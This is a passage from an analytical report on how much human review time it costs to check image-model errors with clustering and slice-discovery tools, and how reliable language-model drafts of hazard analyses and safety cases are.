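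Simpler questions can also make the answers more reliable. When the 2025 KITTI project asked 11 people whether each box held a pedestrian, their answers introduced several hundred new label errors. Asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing gave better results but required twice as many answers.

Agreement measures show whether the criteria work if reviewers vote independently before discussing a case. High agreement does not prove that the reviewers are right. In the study of children's fractures, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they all had the AI's help, which may partly reflect the AI's influence. Guo's annotator gave consistent answers on all 12 repeated images that they decided both times, but missed 4 of the 14 known wrong labels. A team therefore needs images with known answers as well as repeated images.

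With these precautions, inspection is good evidence that a weakness exists, because an assessor can look at the same image and see, for example, a cyclist that the model missed. It gives weaker support for removing errors from the count. A team that removes errors should publish the original score next to the corrected one and apply the same review rules to a sample of the apparent successes.

### What agreement costs

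Two of these projects measured how long their reviewers took. The last column applies their times to 1,000 errors.

| Question | Answers per item | Time per item | Time for 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the X-ray report miss something important? | 1 | About 3 seconds | 1 hour |
| Is it a pedestrian? | 11 | 38 seconds | 11 hours |
| Is it a human, and what is the person doing? | 22 | 57 seconds | 16 hours |
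| The same, with more answers for disputed boxes | 33 | 78 seconds | 22 hours |
| The same, with answers for duplicate boxes combined | 48 | 125 seconds | 35 hours |

A single answer took two to three and a half seconds in both projects, so nearly all the extra time came from asking more people. The X-ray reviewer was fast because most of the disagreements were plainly false. A second radiologist reviewed only the 47 selected cases, so nobody knows how many important findings were among the 5,242 that the first reviewer dismissed.

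These times cover quick decisions about what an image shows but not finding out why the model failed, which can mean searching the training data or, as with the taxi, identifying a bridge. The ImageNet panel needed 1,105 individual verdicts for the 221 new answers alone, before any discussion. Vasudevan and colleagues do not report how many hours that took.

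## Experiments with tools that sort errors before a person looks

Finding out why a model failed usually takes longer than deciding what an image shows, because the cause is rarely clear from a single image. A reviewer has to compare many errors before noticing, for example, that most of the missed people were carrying something bulky. Researchers have built tools that do part of this comparison by sorting errors into groups of similar images. A person then looks at a few images from each group instead of at every error.

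### How HUDD and SAFE group errors

Researchers in Luxembourg and Ottawa developed two of these tools with IEE, a company whose in-car cameras track the driver's eyes and head. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, HUDD.

HUDD turns each failing image into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It starts from the network's wrong answer and works backwards, giving each neuron a score for how much it contributed. A single layer of AlexNet, the 2012 design behind most of the tested models, can yield 169 × 256 = 43,264 scores. HUDD then computes the distance between every pair of images $a$ and $b$ from their scores:

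$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

If there were only two scores per image, an image with (0.9, 0.1) would be 0.14 away from one with (0.8, 0.2) and 1.13 away from one with (0.1, 0.9). The first two images probably failed for the same reason. HUDD starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the most similar clusters. It does this for each layer of the network and keeps the layer that gives the tightest clusters.

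The second tool, SAFE, comes from *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022). It does not need access to the inside of the model, which a car maker may not have if it bought the model from a supplier. SAFE passes each failing image through VGG-16, a separate network already trained to recognise everyday objects. It takes 512 numbers from one of that network's last layers, compresses them to 256 and looks for dense groups of images with a method called DBSCAN. In the paper's worked example, images less than 0.9 apart are neighbours, and a dense group needs at least nine images. DBSCAN treats images in sparse regions as noise, and SAFE leaves most of them out of the clusters it shows to engineers. If nobody looks at the images left out, a car maker would have to qualify the tool.

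People still have to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. For a model that classifies gaze direction, HUDD produced one cluster of images in which the pupil was barely visible and another in which the eye looked straight ahead. The model had no class for looking straight ahead, so more training images with the existing labels would not have helped. Somebody had to notice that the class was missing and add it.

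Both tools also use the clusters to choose images for retraining. Engineers supply a pool of unlabelled images, the tool selects those that resemble the clusters, and people label only these. For the model that classifies the driver's head position, HUDD selected 481 of 4,700 images, and retraining raised accuracy from 44.1% to 68.1%. When Fahmy and colleagues picked the same number of images at random, accuracy rose to 66.3%. Across six models, accuracy was 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points higher with HUDD than with the better of two simpler methods, so most of the improvement came from having more labelled images.

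### A share of 5% that nobody timed

SAFE's best-known result is that engineers need to inspect a median of only 5.12% of the failing images. Attaoui and colleagues calculated this by assuming that an engineer looks at five images per cluster. With $k$ clusters and $n$ failing images, the share is

$$\frac{5k}{n}\times 100\%$$

They tested six models, most of them with ten training runs. The table gives the median results.

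| What the model does | Failing images | Clusters | Images to inspect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects eyeglasses | 822 | 2 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Recognises traffic signs | 2,450 | 9 | 45 | 1.9% |
| Classifies gaze direction | 5,602 | 25 | 125 | 2.2% |
| Classifies head position | 1,519 | 24 | 120 | 8.0% |
| Locates points on the face | 1,554 | 64 | 320 | 21% |
| Detects closed eyes | 492 | 26 | 130 | 26% |

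None of the six models had a share close to the median, which lies halfway between 2.24% and 7.99%. The shares also depend on how many errors a model makes. The gaze and closed-eye models required almost the same number of inspections, but the gaze model made 11 times as many errors, so its share was much lower. The head-position model was wrong on more than half of its test images, an error rate no team would accept in a finished product.

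A low share can also mean that the clusters are too coarse. SAFE found two clusters for the eyeglasses model and HUDD found 14. An engineer who follows SAFE looks at 10 images instead of 70, but may miss causes that HUDD separated.

HUDD's own median, calculated in the same way, is 6.87%. Nobody timed any of this work, and *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) still describes a study of the time saved as future work, as the team had in 2020. The comparison also assumes that engineers would otherwise inspect every error, but a team short of time might look at a random sample instead.

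Some evidence supports the choice of five images. Attaoui and colleagues showed 19 PhD students random images from a cluster and asked them to choose from a list what the images had in common. With 5 images, 89% answered correctly, compared with 84% for 10 and 74% for 15. The differences could be due to chance, and with so few participants the true figure for five images could be anywhere from 67% to 99%. Unlike the students, engineers have no list of possible causes to choose from. The students were also asked only to find the main pattern in a cluster, so their answers don't show how often people overlook a second cause.

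### What a small sample can miss

If 90% of the images in a large cluster show people with a hidden face and the other 10% show a camera fault, five random images have a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of including no camera fault. An engineer would then usually write down "hidden face" and move on.

| Images inspected | Chance of missing a cause in 10% of the cluster |
|---|---|
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 15 | 21% |
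| 29 | 5% |

Looking at more images lowers the risk but may make the main pattern harder to see, and there are hints of this in the students' results. HUDD can also show a whole cluster as an animation, at 100 images a minute. Each image appears for 0.6 seconds, which may be long enough to notice a mask but probably not a faint reflection.

Rare causes need much larger samples. To be 95% confident of seeing a cause that accounts for 1% of all errors, a reviewer has to look at 299 random errors, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. Assuming one minute per image, this takes about five hours. If there are only 1,000 errors, 258 are enough.

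Even these figures hold only if the reviewer recognises the cause the first time it appears. A reviewer who notices the pattern only after seeing a second example needs 473 images for the same confidence.

Clustering could reduce this work from 258 images to 100 if an engineer inspects five images from each of 20 clusters. If the ten images with a rare cause form their own cluster, all five that the engineer inspects from it will show that cause. Whether this works depends on how well the tool separates rare causes from common ones.

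### The comparison of 99 pipelines

In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) tested 99 combinations of methods for describing, compressing and clustering images. They needed errors with known causes, so they took images that six models had classified correctly and altered them until the models failed. They drew masks and sunglasses on drivers, blurred or darkened images, and placed objects such as a washing machine on the back seat of a car. This gave 1,990 altered images covering 29 combinations of model and cause.

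The experiments measured purity, the largest share of a cluster's images that have the same cause, and coverage, the share of causes that have their own cluster. The recommended combination, VGG-16 with DBSCAN, averaged 94.3% purity and 96.7% coverage. It did worst on the model that detects children left alone in cars, where purity was 80% and one of the five causes had no cluster.

Vectors based on the model's own neurons, as in HUDD, generally gave less pure clusters than features from a separate network. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that this is because blur and darkness affect the whole image. A model may respond differently to two blurred faces if one has a shadow on the mouth and the other has a shadow on the eyes, so the images end up in different clusters even though blur caused both failures.

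In these experiments, a cause counts as covered if at least 90% of the images in some cluster have it. If the other 10% have a different cause, a person who looks at five random images from the cluster will miss it 59% of the time.

The results for rare causes were weaker. In another test, which varied how often each cause occurred, the recommended combination covered every cause that accounted for more than 18% of a model's failing images, but only 85% of the less frequent ones. None of the combinations did well on causes that accounted for less than 5% of failing images, which are also the ones a reviewer working without a tool is most likely to overlook.

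The researchers estimate that the recommended combination saves 91% of the inspection work, but this counts a whole cluster as a single image. They argue that an animation makes the common feature quick to spot. If an engineer instead looks at five images per cluster, as in the SAFE calculation, the saving is much smaller.

| Source of features and clustering method | Clusters | Causes covered (of 29) | Images at five per cluster | Share of all images |
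|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, K-means | 18 | 15 | 90 | 5% |
| VGG-16, K-means | 24 | 20 | 120 | 6% |
| Xception, DBSCAN | 97 | 25 | 485 | 24% |
| Inception-V3, DBSCAN | 161 | 29 | 805 | 40% |
| VGG-16, DBSCAN (recommended) | 174 | 28 | 870 | 44% |

The two combinations that require the engineer to inspect about 5% of the images miss between a third and half of the causes. Covering nearly all the causes requires inspecting 40% or more of the images, because the tool splits each cause into about six clusters and the engineer has to recognise the same cause six times. That is still 56% to 60% fewer images than inspecting them all.

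Real errors may be harder to sort than these, because a white mask drawn on a face is easy to see and each altered image had one known cause. Three of the models also made errors of their own whose likely causes the researchers could infer from the simulator's settings. The recommended combination covered all of those causes, but purity fell to 87%.

### Fifteen people and 60 groups of images

Even a pure cluster is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with two slice discovery tools, Domino and PlaneSpot. Such tools look for groups of similar images on which a model does badly, without anyone specifying in advance what the images might have in common.

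The model detected objects in everyday photographs. The researchers selected 20 groups with each tool and made another 20 by drawing errors at random. Each group contained up to 20 images of one kind of object, such as trains or broccoli. The 15 participants, all computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning, looked at 12 groups each and described where they thought the model failed. They did not know how each group had been made.

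Johnson and colleagues then looked for new images that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if

$$\text{accuracy on all images of the object} - \text{accuracy on images that fit the description} > 0.2$$

For example, the description "trains at night" would be correct if the model found 80% of all trains but only 50% of those at night. The researchers found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

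| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, while PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors could be due to chance. The result for random errors also matters for manual review, because about two in three of the patterns people described in an unsorted sample were not real weaknesses of the model by this measure.

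Descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct than descriptions in general. When at least 15 of the 20 images in a tool's group fitted the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% across all the tools' groups. This is because the tools are designed to select errors. Suppose a detector misses 10% of all pedestrians, and also 10% of the 2,000 in the test set who carry umbrellas. A tool can easily fill a group of 20 from the roughly 200 missed pedestrians with umbrellas. A reviewer will conclude that umbrellas make the detector miss people, although it finds pedestrians with umbrellas as often as anyone else. To discover this, the reviewer also has to look at the pedestrians with umbrellas whom the detector found.

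People also interpreted the same images differently. Three participants described each group, and their descriptions all matched for only 25% of the tools' groups and all differed for 30%. A team that gives each group to one engineer would not notice such disagreements.

The participants reported spending 30 to 55 minutes on the whole task, including the instructions, or about 2.5 to 4.6 minutes per group. Though self-reported, these times are closer to a measurement of labour than anything published about HUDD or SAFE. They don't include the checks, in which Johnson and colleagues confirmed by hand up to 40 matching images for each description, twice as many as the participant had seen when writing it.

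Experienced engineers who know their own detector might do better than students looking at photographs of giraffes. They would still need to test their explanations on new images before spending money on more data.

### Descriptions written by AI models

Newer tools use language models to suggest what is wrong. Domino already did this in a simple form. It relies on CLIP, a 2021 model trained on captioned images that can measure how well a phrase fits an image. Domino groups the images and then looks for a phrase that fits each group.

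According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), which applies slice discovery to image generators, grouping images first often produces groups that make little sense because the vectors mix different properties. Two images might be close because they have similar backgrounds, similar poses or a bit of both. More recent tools therefore start by having a model tag each image with properties such as "night" or "partly hidden". A program then looks for tags or combinations of tags with many errors.

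*HiBug2* (2025) works this way and also predicts which combinations missing from the test data could cause errors. On some of these, the accuracy of the models it examined fell by up to 64.6%, though a drop that large was not typical. A random sample of the existing errors could not have revealed any of these weaknesses.

Tags for a whole image are less useful for a pedestrian detector, which may find four people in a picture and miss a fifth behind a car door. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model proposes patterns of failure, and a vision-language model (which handles both images and text) searches for them in particular regions of the image. A statistical test determines which patterns are kept. For the same paper, experts did one careful inspection of real failures by several object detectors and marked groups of them as a reference for evaluating such tools.

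*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) tests another approach, which keeps a person involved throughout. A program picks errors, and a person says whether each one belongs to a suspected group. The program learns from the answers and looks for more errors that belong to the group. The experiments used software that recognises toxic text, so the results may not carry over to images.

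A convincing description can still be wrong about the cause. *CB-SLICE* (2026) warns that a separate language model has no connection to the internal logic of the model being examined and may give an inaccurate or biased explanation. For example, the language model might attribute a detector's errors to rain in the images when reflections on the road caused them. *CB-SLICE* avoids the separate model by working with networks that first predict named concepts and then base their answer on them, but a team has to build its detector that way from the start.

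Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, translate an ordinary network's internal vectors into those of the vision-language model CLIP. They examined a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as trucks and frogs. When the network makes an error and CLIP also names the wrong class from the translated vector, the network probably misread the image. If CLIP names the right class, the network read the image properly but made its mistake in the last step. About 40% of the errors were of the first kind and 60% of the second. Sorting errors this way helps developers decide which part of the network to retrain.

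The method works only for images that CLIP classifies correctly, so it cannot explain errors that both models make. Experts also have to list the relevant concepts. For trucks, the list had six of the 18 concepts in the study, including wheels and metal.

### Errors that nobody has labelled

All the tools for sorting test errors start from a list of failures, which a program compiles by comparing the model's output with the labels. A car on the road has no labels, so another program has to estimate when the model is wrong.

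Hu and colleagues also tried this and detected errors with an accuracy of about 80%. The usefulness of such a monitor depends on how rare errors are. Suppose a detector is wrong on 500 of 10,000 images and the monitor judges 80% of both the right and the wrong outputs correctly. The monitor flags 400 of the errors and 1,900 correct outputs. A reviewer has to look at 2,300 images to find 400 errors and never sees the other 100.

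*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) describes a program that corrects dangerous errors in medical diagnosis without human review. One part estimates from the classifier's confidence scores whether an answer is wrong, and another estimates whether the error is dangerous, such as calling a malignant skin lesion benign. If the answer is probably both wrong and dangerous, the program switches to the most likely diagnosis in the other category. An expert has to define beforehand which confusions are dangerous.

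| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign skin lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant skin lesion called benign | 67 | 70 |
| Healthy prostate tissue called cancerous | 55 | 52 |
| Cancerous prostate tissue called healthy | 136 | 115 |

Dangerous errors on skin lesions fell by 34.1% in total, but all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The program missed three more malignant lesions than the classifier did alone. Since a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy, the 34.1% drop is weak evidence of improved safety. In the prostate results, missed cancers fell by 21.

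Used as a filter for human review, the error detector would have missed most of the classifier's errors. The published precision and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall) imply that it flagged about 121 of 314 errors on skin lesions and 64 of 670 on prostate tissue. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates deliberately made it flag sparingly, because a false flag can turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. Many more false flags would be acceptable in a filter that only passes images to a person.

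Companies with cars on the road face the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody can watch all the footage, and some have described how they select it. In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, said the company had written 221 triggers that made customers' cars send back video clips, for example when the camera and radar disagreed. Tesla's cars needed a supervising driver at the time. Cruise, which later ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, explained in 2020 that its software compared the predicted movements of other road users with their actual movements and collected the cases with large differences.

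Neither company's account included how many clips people watched, how long this took or how many real errors the triggers missed. Operators' crash statistics do not supply these figures, because they leave out errors that ended harmlessly. Comparing camera and radar data reveals no error when both sensors miss the same person, and software cannot compare a prediction with reality for a pedestrian it never detected.

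An operator could estimate how many errors its triggers miss by having people watch a random sample of unflagged clips. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one unflagged clip in 10,000 contains an error, they would have to watch about 30,000 clips without finding an error. At ten seconds per clip, this would take about 83 hours.

### The part of error review that gets shorter

These tools mainly shorten the search for patterns among errors and do much less to establish whether each error is real. Most of the models in the HUDD and SAFE experiments used simulated images, whose labels come from the simulator's settings. In real photographs, a pedestrian the labeller missed looks much like one the labeller boxed, so sorting images by appearance will not reliably separate wrong labels from wrong outputs.

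A rough calculation shows how much this matters by treating the 1,990 images in the pipeline comparison as if they were real road photographs whose labels needed checking.

| Step | Every error separately | With 174 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Check that each error is real | 21 hours | 21 hours |
| Look for causes | 33 hours | 7 to 13 hours |
| Test 28 causes on 40 new images each | Less than 1 hour | Less than 1 hour |
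| Total | About 55 hours | 29 to 35 hours |

The first row uses the 38 seconds per box that the KITTI project needed for 11 answers, and the second uses an assumed minute per error or the students' times per group. The last row allows two seconds per image. With these times, the tool reduces the search for causes by 60% to 78% and the whole review by 36% to 47%. The times come from different tasks, so the totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The totals also leave out the work of finding the new images and deciding how dangerous each cause is.

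That last decision depends on what the system does with the model's output. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of a bag in a child seat, which might often cause a false alarm but no hazard, whereas a misread gaze could keep the car from detecting that the driver is not watching the road. A tool can cluster both kinds of error, but an engineer has to know how the car responds to them.

The saving also shrinks as the model improves. If a detector close to release makes only 100 errors and the tool sorts them into 20 clusters, a person who looks at five images per cluster looks at all 100.

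## Tests of software that drafts hazard analyses and safety arguments

The danger of misreading a driver's gaze depends on the rest of the car. Engineers assess this danger in the hazard analysis at the start of a project and defend the result in the safety case at the end. Both documents are long, and language models can draft them in minutes. Most tests compare the drafts with experts' work, but few record how long people take to review them.

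### Functions, failures and situations

Car makers use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which is part of ISO 26262. Engineers list what the system does, how each function can fail, and the situations in which it could fail. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) did this by hand for SimLingo, a simulated driving system that takes instructions in ordinary language. They listed five functions, such as rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking or reversing. This makes 45 combinations, even if each function can fail in only one way.

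Engineers then rate each dangerous combination for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (how common the situation is, E1 to E4) and controllability (how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm, C1 to C3). A table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. The result is the same as adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary quality control is enough.

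System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead, such as the command to brake. Analysts consider what would happen if each command were absent, wrong, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or too short. They call the dangerous cases unsafe control actions, then look for loss scenarios, the events that could cause them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found language models effective at working through this checklist.

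With either method, a program can give the model one combination or command at a time, so that the model skips none. The model can still miss a danger if people left the relevant situation off the list. The same can happen when it drafts test scenarios from an incomplete ODD.

### Risk ratings for 3,000 expert cases

Wu, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) tested the ratings in a large comparison, *SAFARI*. They collected 3,000 cases from HARA workshops in the car industry. All the cases concern one malfunction, a car that accelerates when it should not, but the road, weather, speeds and other road users vary. Two safety engineers reviewed every case and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior colleague settled the rest.

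Nine models, including GPT-5.5, then analysed 1,000 of the cases. Each did so twice, once with three solved examples and once with the same examples plus an instruction to write out its reasoning first. For comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a few simple rules, such as rating severity S3 whenever the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

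| Rating | Best of 18 model runs | Simple rules | Runs that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 |

Controllability was a particular problem. In one case, a car is slowing down at a junction at 40 km/h while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead, about three seconds away. The experts rated this S3, E4 and C1, which adds up to 8, or ASIL B. The model gave the same severity and exposure but rated controllability C3, which made it ASIL D. That mistake would create unnecessary work for the company, but rating a hazard too low is more dangerous.

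When the models wrote out their reasoning, they gave a QM rating to 41.0% of the cases that experts had put in levels A to C, up from 14.9%. For level C, the highest in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A team that accepted these ratings would set no ASIL requirements for those hazards. Yet a run with written reasoning had the best plain accuracy, 53.3%, probably because QM is so common in the data that choosing it often raises accuracy.

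Wu and colleagues conclude that the models often describe hazards plausibly but rate them badly. Their scores support only part of this conclusion. An AI judge, whose marks correlated closely with engineers' marks, gave the models nearly full marks for naming the people at risk. But the best model scored only 0.20 out of 1 for connecting the event to its causes and the situation. The models often left out curves, slippery surfaces or poor visibility.

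Some of these marks may be too harsh. In a published example, the experts' description includes a downhill road and the model's does not, but the scenario printed with them doesn't include one either. Stronger models have also appeared since the test. Even so, an engineer using these drafts would have had to check every rating, and Wu and colleagues did not measure how long that takes.

Other tests found better ratings. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* describes a method that scores how severe, frequent and detectable the failures of each part of a system are. Its risk scores were 70–90% accurate when compared with an expert's, but the test used only "several" diagrams of automotive systems.

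### Useful, useless and missing entries

A reviewer has to read every entry the software drafts, including the bad ones. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a large language model drafted 50 unsafe control actions for an aircraft's automatic brakes. People judged 39 of them correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 wrong. An engineer then reviewed and extended the list before the model drafted 50 loss scenarios, of which 49 were useful.

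Results were much worse for a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, when no human took part. Only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense, according to *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026). The safeguards the models proposed were mostly procedures for people to follow.

If reviewing an entry takes $t$ minutes and a share $p$ of the entries are worth keeping, reviewers spend $t/p$ minutes for each good entry. The table uses an assumed review time of two minutes per entry.

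| Draft | Share worth keeping | Review time per good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Loss scenarios for aircraft brakes | 98% | 2.0 minutes |
| Unsafe control actions for aircraft brakes | 78% | 2.6 minutes |
| HAZOP, best result | 37% | 5.4 minutes |
| HAZOP, worst result | 19% | 10.5 minutes |

An engineer who can write a good entry in five minutes would save time with the first two drafts and lose time with the others. However, the brake example comes from the STPA handbook, so the model's training data may have included a worked solution.

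None of these percentages measures how many hazards the model missed. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) tested this by running the same STPA extraction several times and combining the answers. The share of unsafe control actions found rose quickly over the first few runs, then levelled off at around 92%. If each run had an independent 60% chance of finding any given action, four runs would find 97% and six would find 99.6%. The plateau at 92% suggests that the models overlook some actions every time, so somebody has to find the remaining 8% in another way.

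Several less favourable results come from older models. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites one experiment in which 64% of a model's answers contained useful information and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 identified. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in stand-alone analyses by ChatGPT and Gemini. Current models would probably do better on the same tasks.

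Some problems with the tools need separate checks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) lists the hazards of an AI analysis tool, including invented safety standards and results that change from run to run without the user knowing. One model listed eight possible losses for automatic emergency braking. They included collisions caused by unintended braking, but also lost consumer trust, fines and warranty claims. STPA permits such entries, but each one takes some of the reviewer's attention.

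### Templates and a company's own documents

The safety case has to connect each hazard to evidence that the team has dealt with it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a template, which is a blueprint for a whole case, from a pattern, which is a reusable piece of argument. Yu and colleagues wrote two patterns for SimLingo, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. Each has blanks that the analyst fills with details of the system.

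A language model can fill such blanks, but without the company's files it can only guess what evidence exists. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an agent, a model that chooses which searches to run. The agent starts with a legal requirement and a short product description, searches the company's design documents and test reports, and refines its searches based on what it finds. It then writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence that refers to those documents.

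The agent was tested on a camera and sensor system that detects wildfires. The requirements came from the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, so the arguments concern security rather than physical safety. For seven requirements, the agent wrote 70 arguments with 356 items of evidence, and 307 of those items (86.2%) referred to a source. The agent cited only 42 different sources, each about seven times on average.

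The 86.2% figure measures whether a reference exists, not whether the document supports the claim. Ikhwantri and colleagues treat the other 49 items as useful signs of gaps in the documentation, but the agent may also have failed to find documents that exist, so someone has to check.

A second program judged whether the evidence supported the claims. It was right on 88% of 24 test pairs from an independent auditor's records, but with so few pairs, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 96%. The product's owner, who is also a co-author, reviewed a sample of the program's decisions and agreed with only 42% of those from this version. The other 58% may include some answers of "unsure".

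The agent used a fairly small model that the company could run on its own computers, so confidential files stayed in-house. A stronger model might search better. Ikhwantri and colleagues do not report how long people took to review the arguments or would have needed to write them.

### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a reason why a safety argument may fail. If the argument is that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, a possible defeater is unexpected turbulence higher up. Engineers search for defeaters to find an argument's weak points before an accident happens.

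Early tests of automatic search used published examples. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 14 works for NASA, eight of which tested the models' performance. In one test, a model searched for defeaters of 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had written. But the human answers in such tests came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have reproduced their training data. Graydon and Lehman also note that the examples were small and academic, and conclude that the studies had not shown the method to be effective.

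*People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT and Gemini searched for defeaters in a report on a real engineering project. Both found similar main risks, such as unsound tools and incomplete requirements, and each found some that the other missed. Bloomfield found the search useful as a second opinion. The models missed the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although they found its general class.

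The experiment also used capture-recapture, the method the SMIRK team used for faults in its documents, to estimate the total number of defeaters. The models listed about 40 between them, and the overlap between their lists gave an estimate of about 70. Bloomfield and Rushby call this speculative. Two models trained on similar data are likely to find the same defeaters, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate, so the true number could be well above 70.

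Finding more defeaters creates more work, because somebody has to decide which ones matter and record why. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for this. From 46 papers and their own experience, they derived 16 criteria for good records. The card has six parts:

- what the defeater challenges, and how it came to light
- why it matters, and which assumptions it rests on
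- who or what found it, including any software
- when it arises
- where in the system and under which conditions it applies
- how the team will deal with it, and what risk remains

The form discourages entries that amount to "unless it doesn't work", which Gohar and colleagues found in the literature. It also helps an engineer who takes over another engineer's work. Gohar and colleagues tried the form on a drone and on a device made of DNA, and left user tests for future work.

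Their example of a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft shows why somebody still has to read a completed card critically. According to the card, evasive manoeuvres with a delay of more than 1.5 seconds broke a two-second limit, but a delay can exceed 1.5 seconds and still be within that limit. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing near the sun, which would not fix radar clutter, another cause listed on the card. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many harmless defeaters and leaves out the serious ones to make its case look strong.

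### Formal checks in milliseconds

Some evidence can come from mathematical proof, which depends less on a reader's judgement. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automated much of this work for models of robot control software. It has four steps:

1. An engineer rewrites a requirement using a template, with the exact names of the states and events in the software model.
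2. A program turns it into an assertion, a formal statement that other software can check.
3. A verification tool tries to prove the assertion or find a case that violates it.
4. A program adds the result to the safety case.

Two requirements for a robot that unscrews laptop screens are that a component must always send an image when another requests it and that the planning software must never get stuck. Yan and colleagues compared the generated assertions with ones that people had written earlier, and the two sets gave the same pass or fail results every time.

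The second and fourth steps took milliseconds, and less than 0.7 seconds in total for the largest example. These times were measured, whereas the times for people are estimates from the researchers' experience. The table applies the estimates to 30 requirements, on the assumption that an expert working by hand can go straight from the original wording to an assertion.

| Task | Expert by hand | With the software |
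|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a requirement using a template | Not needed | 5–10 minutes |
| Write an assertion | 3–10 minutes | Milliseconds |
| Update the safety case | 1–2 minutes | Milliseconds |
| Human time for 30 requirements | 2–6 hours | 2.5–5 hours |

On the first version of a system, such an expert might therefore save nothing. A team that would have structured its requirements anyway saves the full two to six hours, and an engineer who cannot write assertions gains the most. The software also saves time on later versions. It can repeat the checks and update the safety case without manual rewriting if the control software changes but the requirements stay the same. If a check fails, an engineer still has to find out why.

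The checks cover control logic but not what a neural network recognises. They can prove that the laptop robot's software always passes on an image, but not that the robot will find the screws in that image. A car maker could check the rules for braking this way, but would still need test data and error review for the pedestrian detector.

### Whether a draft saves work or weakens the review

Supporters of automatic drafting think the main problem is that documents take too long to produce. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes expert workshops and repeated reviews as a bottleneck, though it also warns against simply asking a model for a list. According to Siddique, some vendors and consultants claim to cut certification work by 60–80%. Savings of that size are conceivable if most of the work is typing, formatting and looking up documents,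 and if an expert can quickly spot a bad entry.

Graydon and Lehman reply that thinking is the hard part and that nobody can automate it. They doubt that a company can save much by automating "some typing". Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers come to understand a system by struggling to write its safety case. A regulator wants evidence of that understanding as well as a finished document, but an engineer who only approves a draft may not have gained that understanding.

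An experiment with 285 claims from real safety cases supports part of this second view. Bloomfield and Rushby had Gemini Pro translate the claims into simple logical statements and back into English. The meaning survived for 249 claims and was changed or lost for the other 36 (13%). In one, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became just "complexities". They suggest that a claim that is hard to formalise may be too complex or incomplete, and so needs attention. A person who got stuck on such a claim might notice the problem, which stays hidden if a model simplifies the claim without flagging the change. Newer models would probably lose less meaning, but translating back does not reveal every mistake, because a wrong logical statement can still produce fluent, consistent English.

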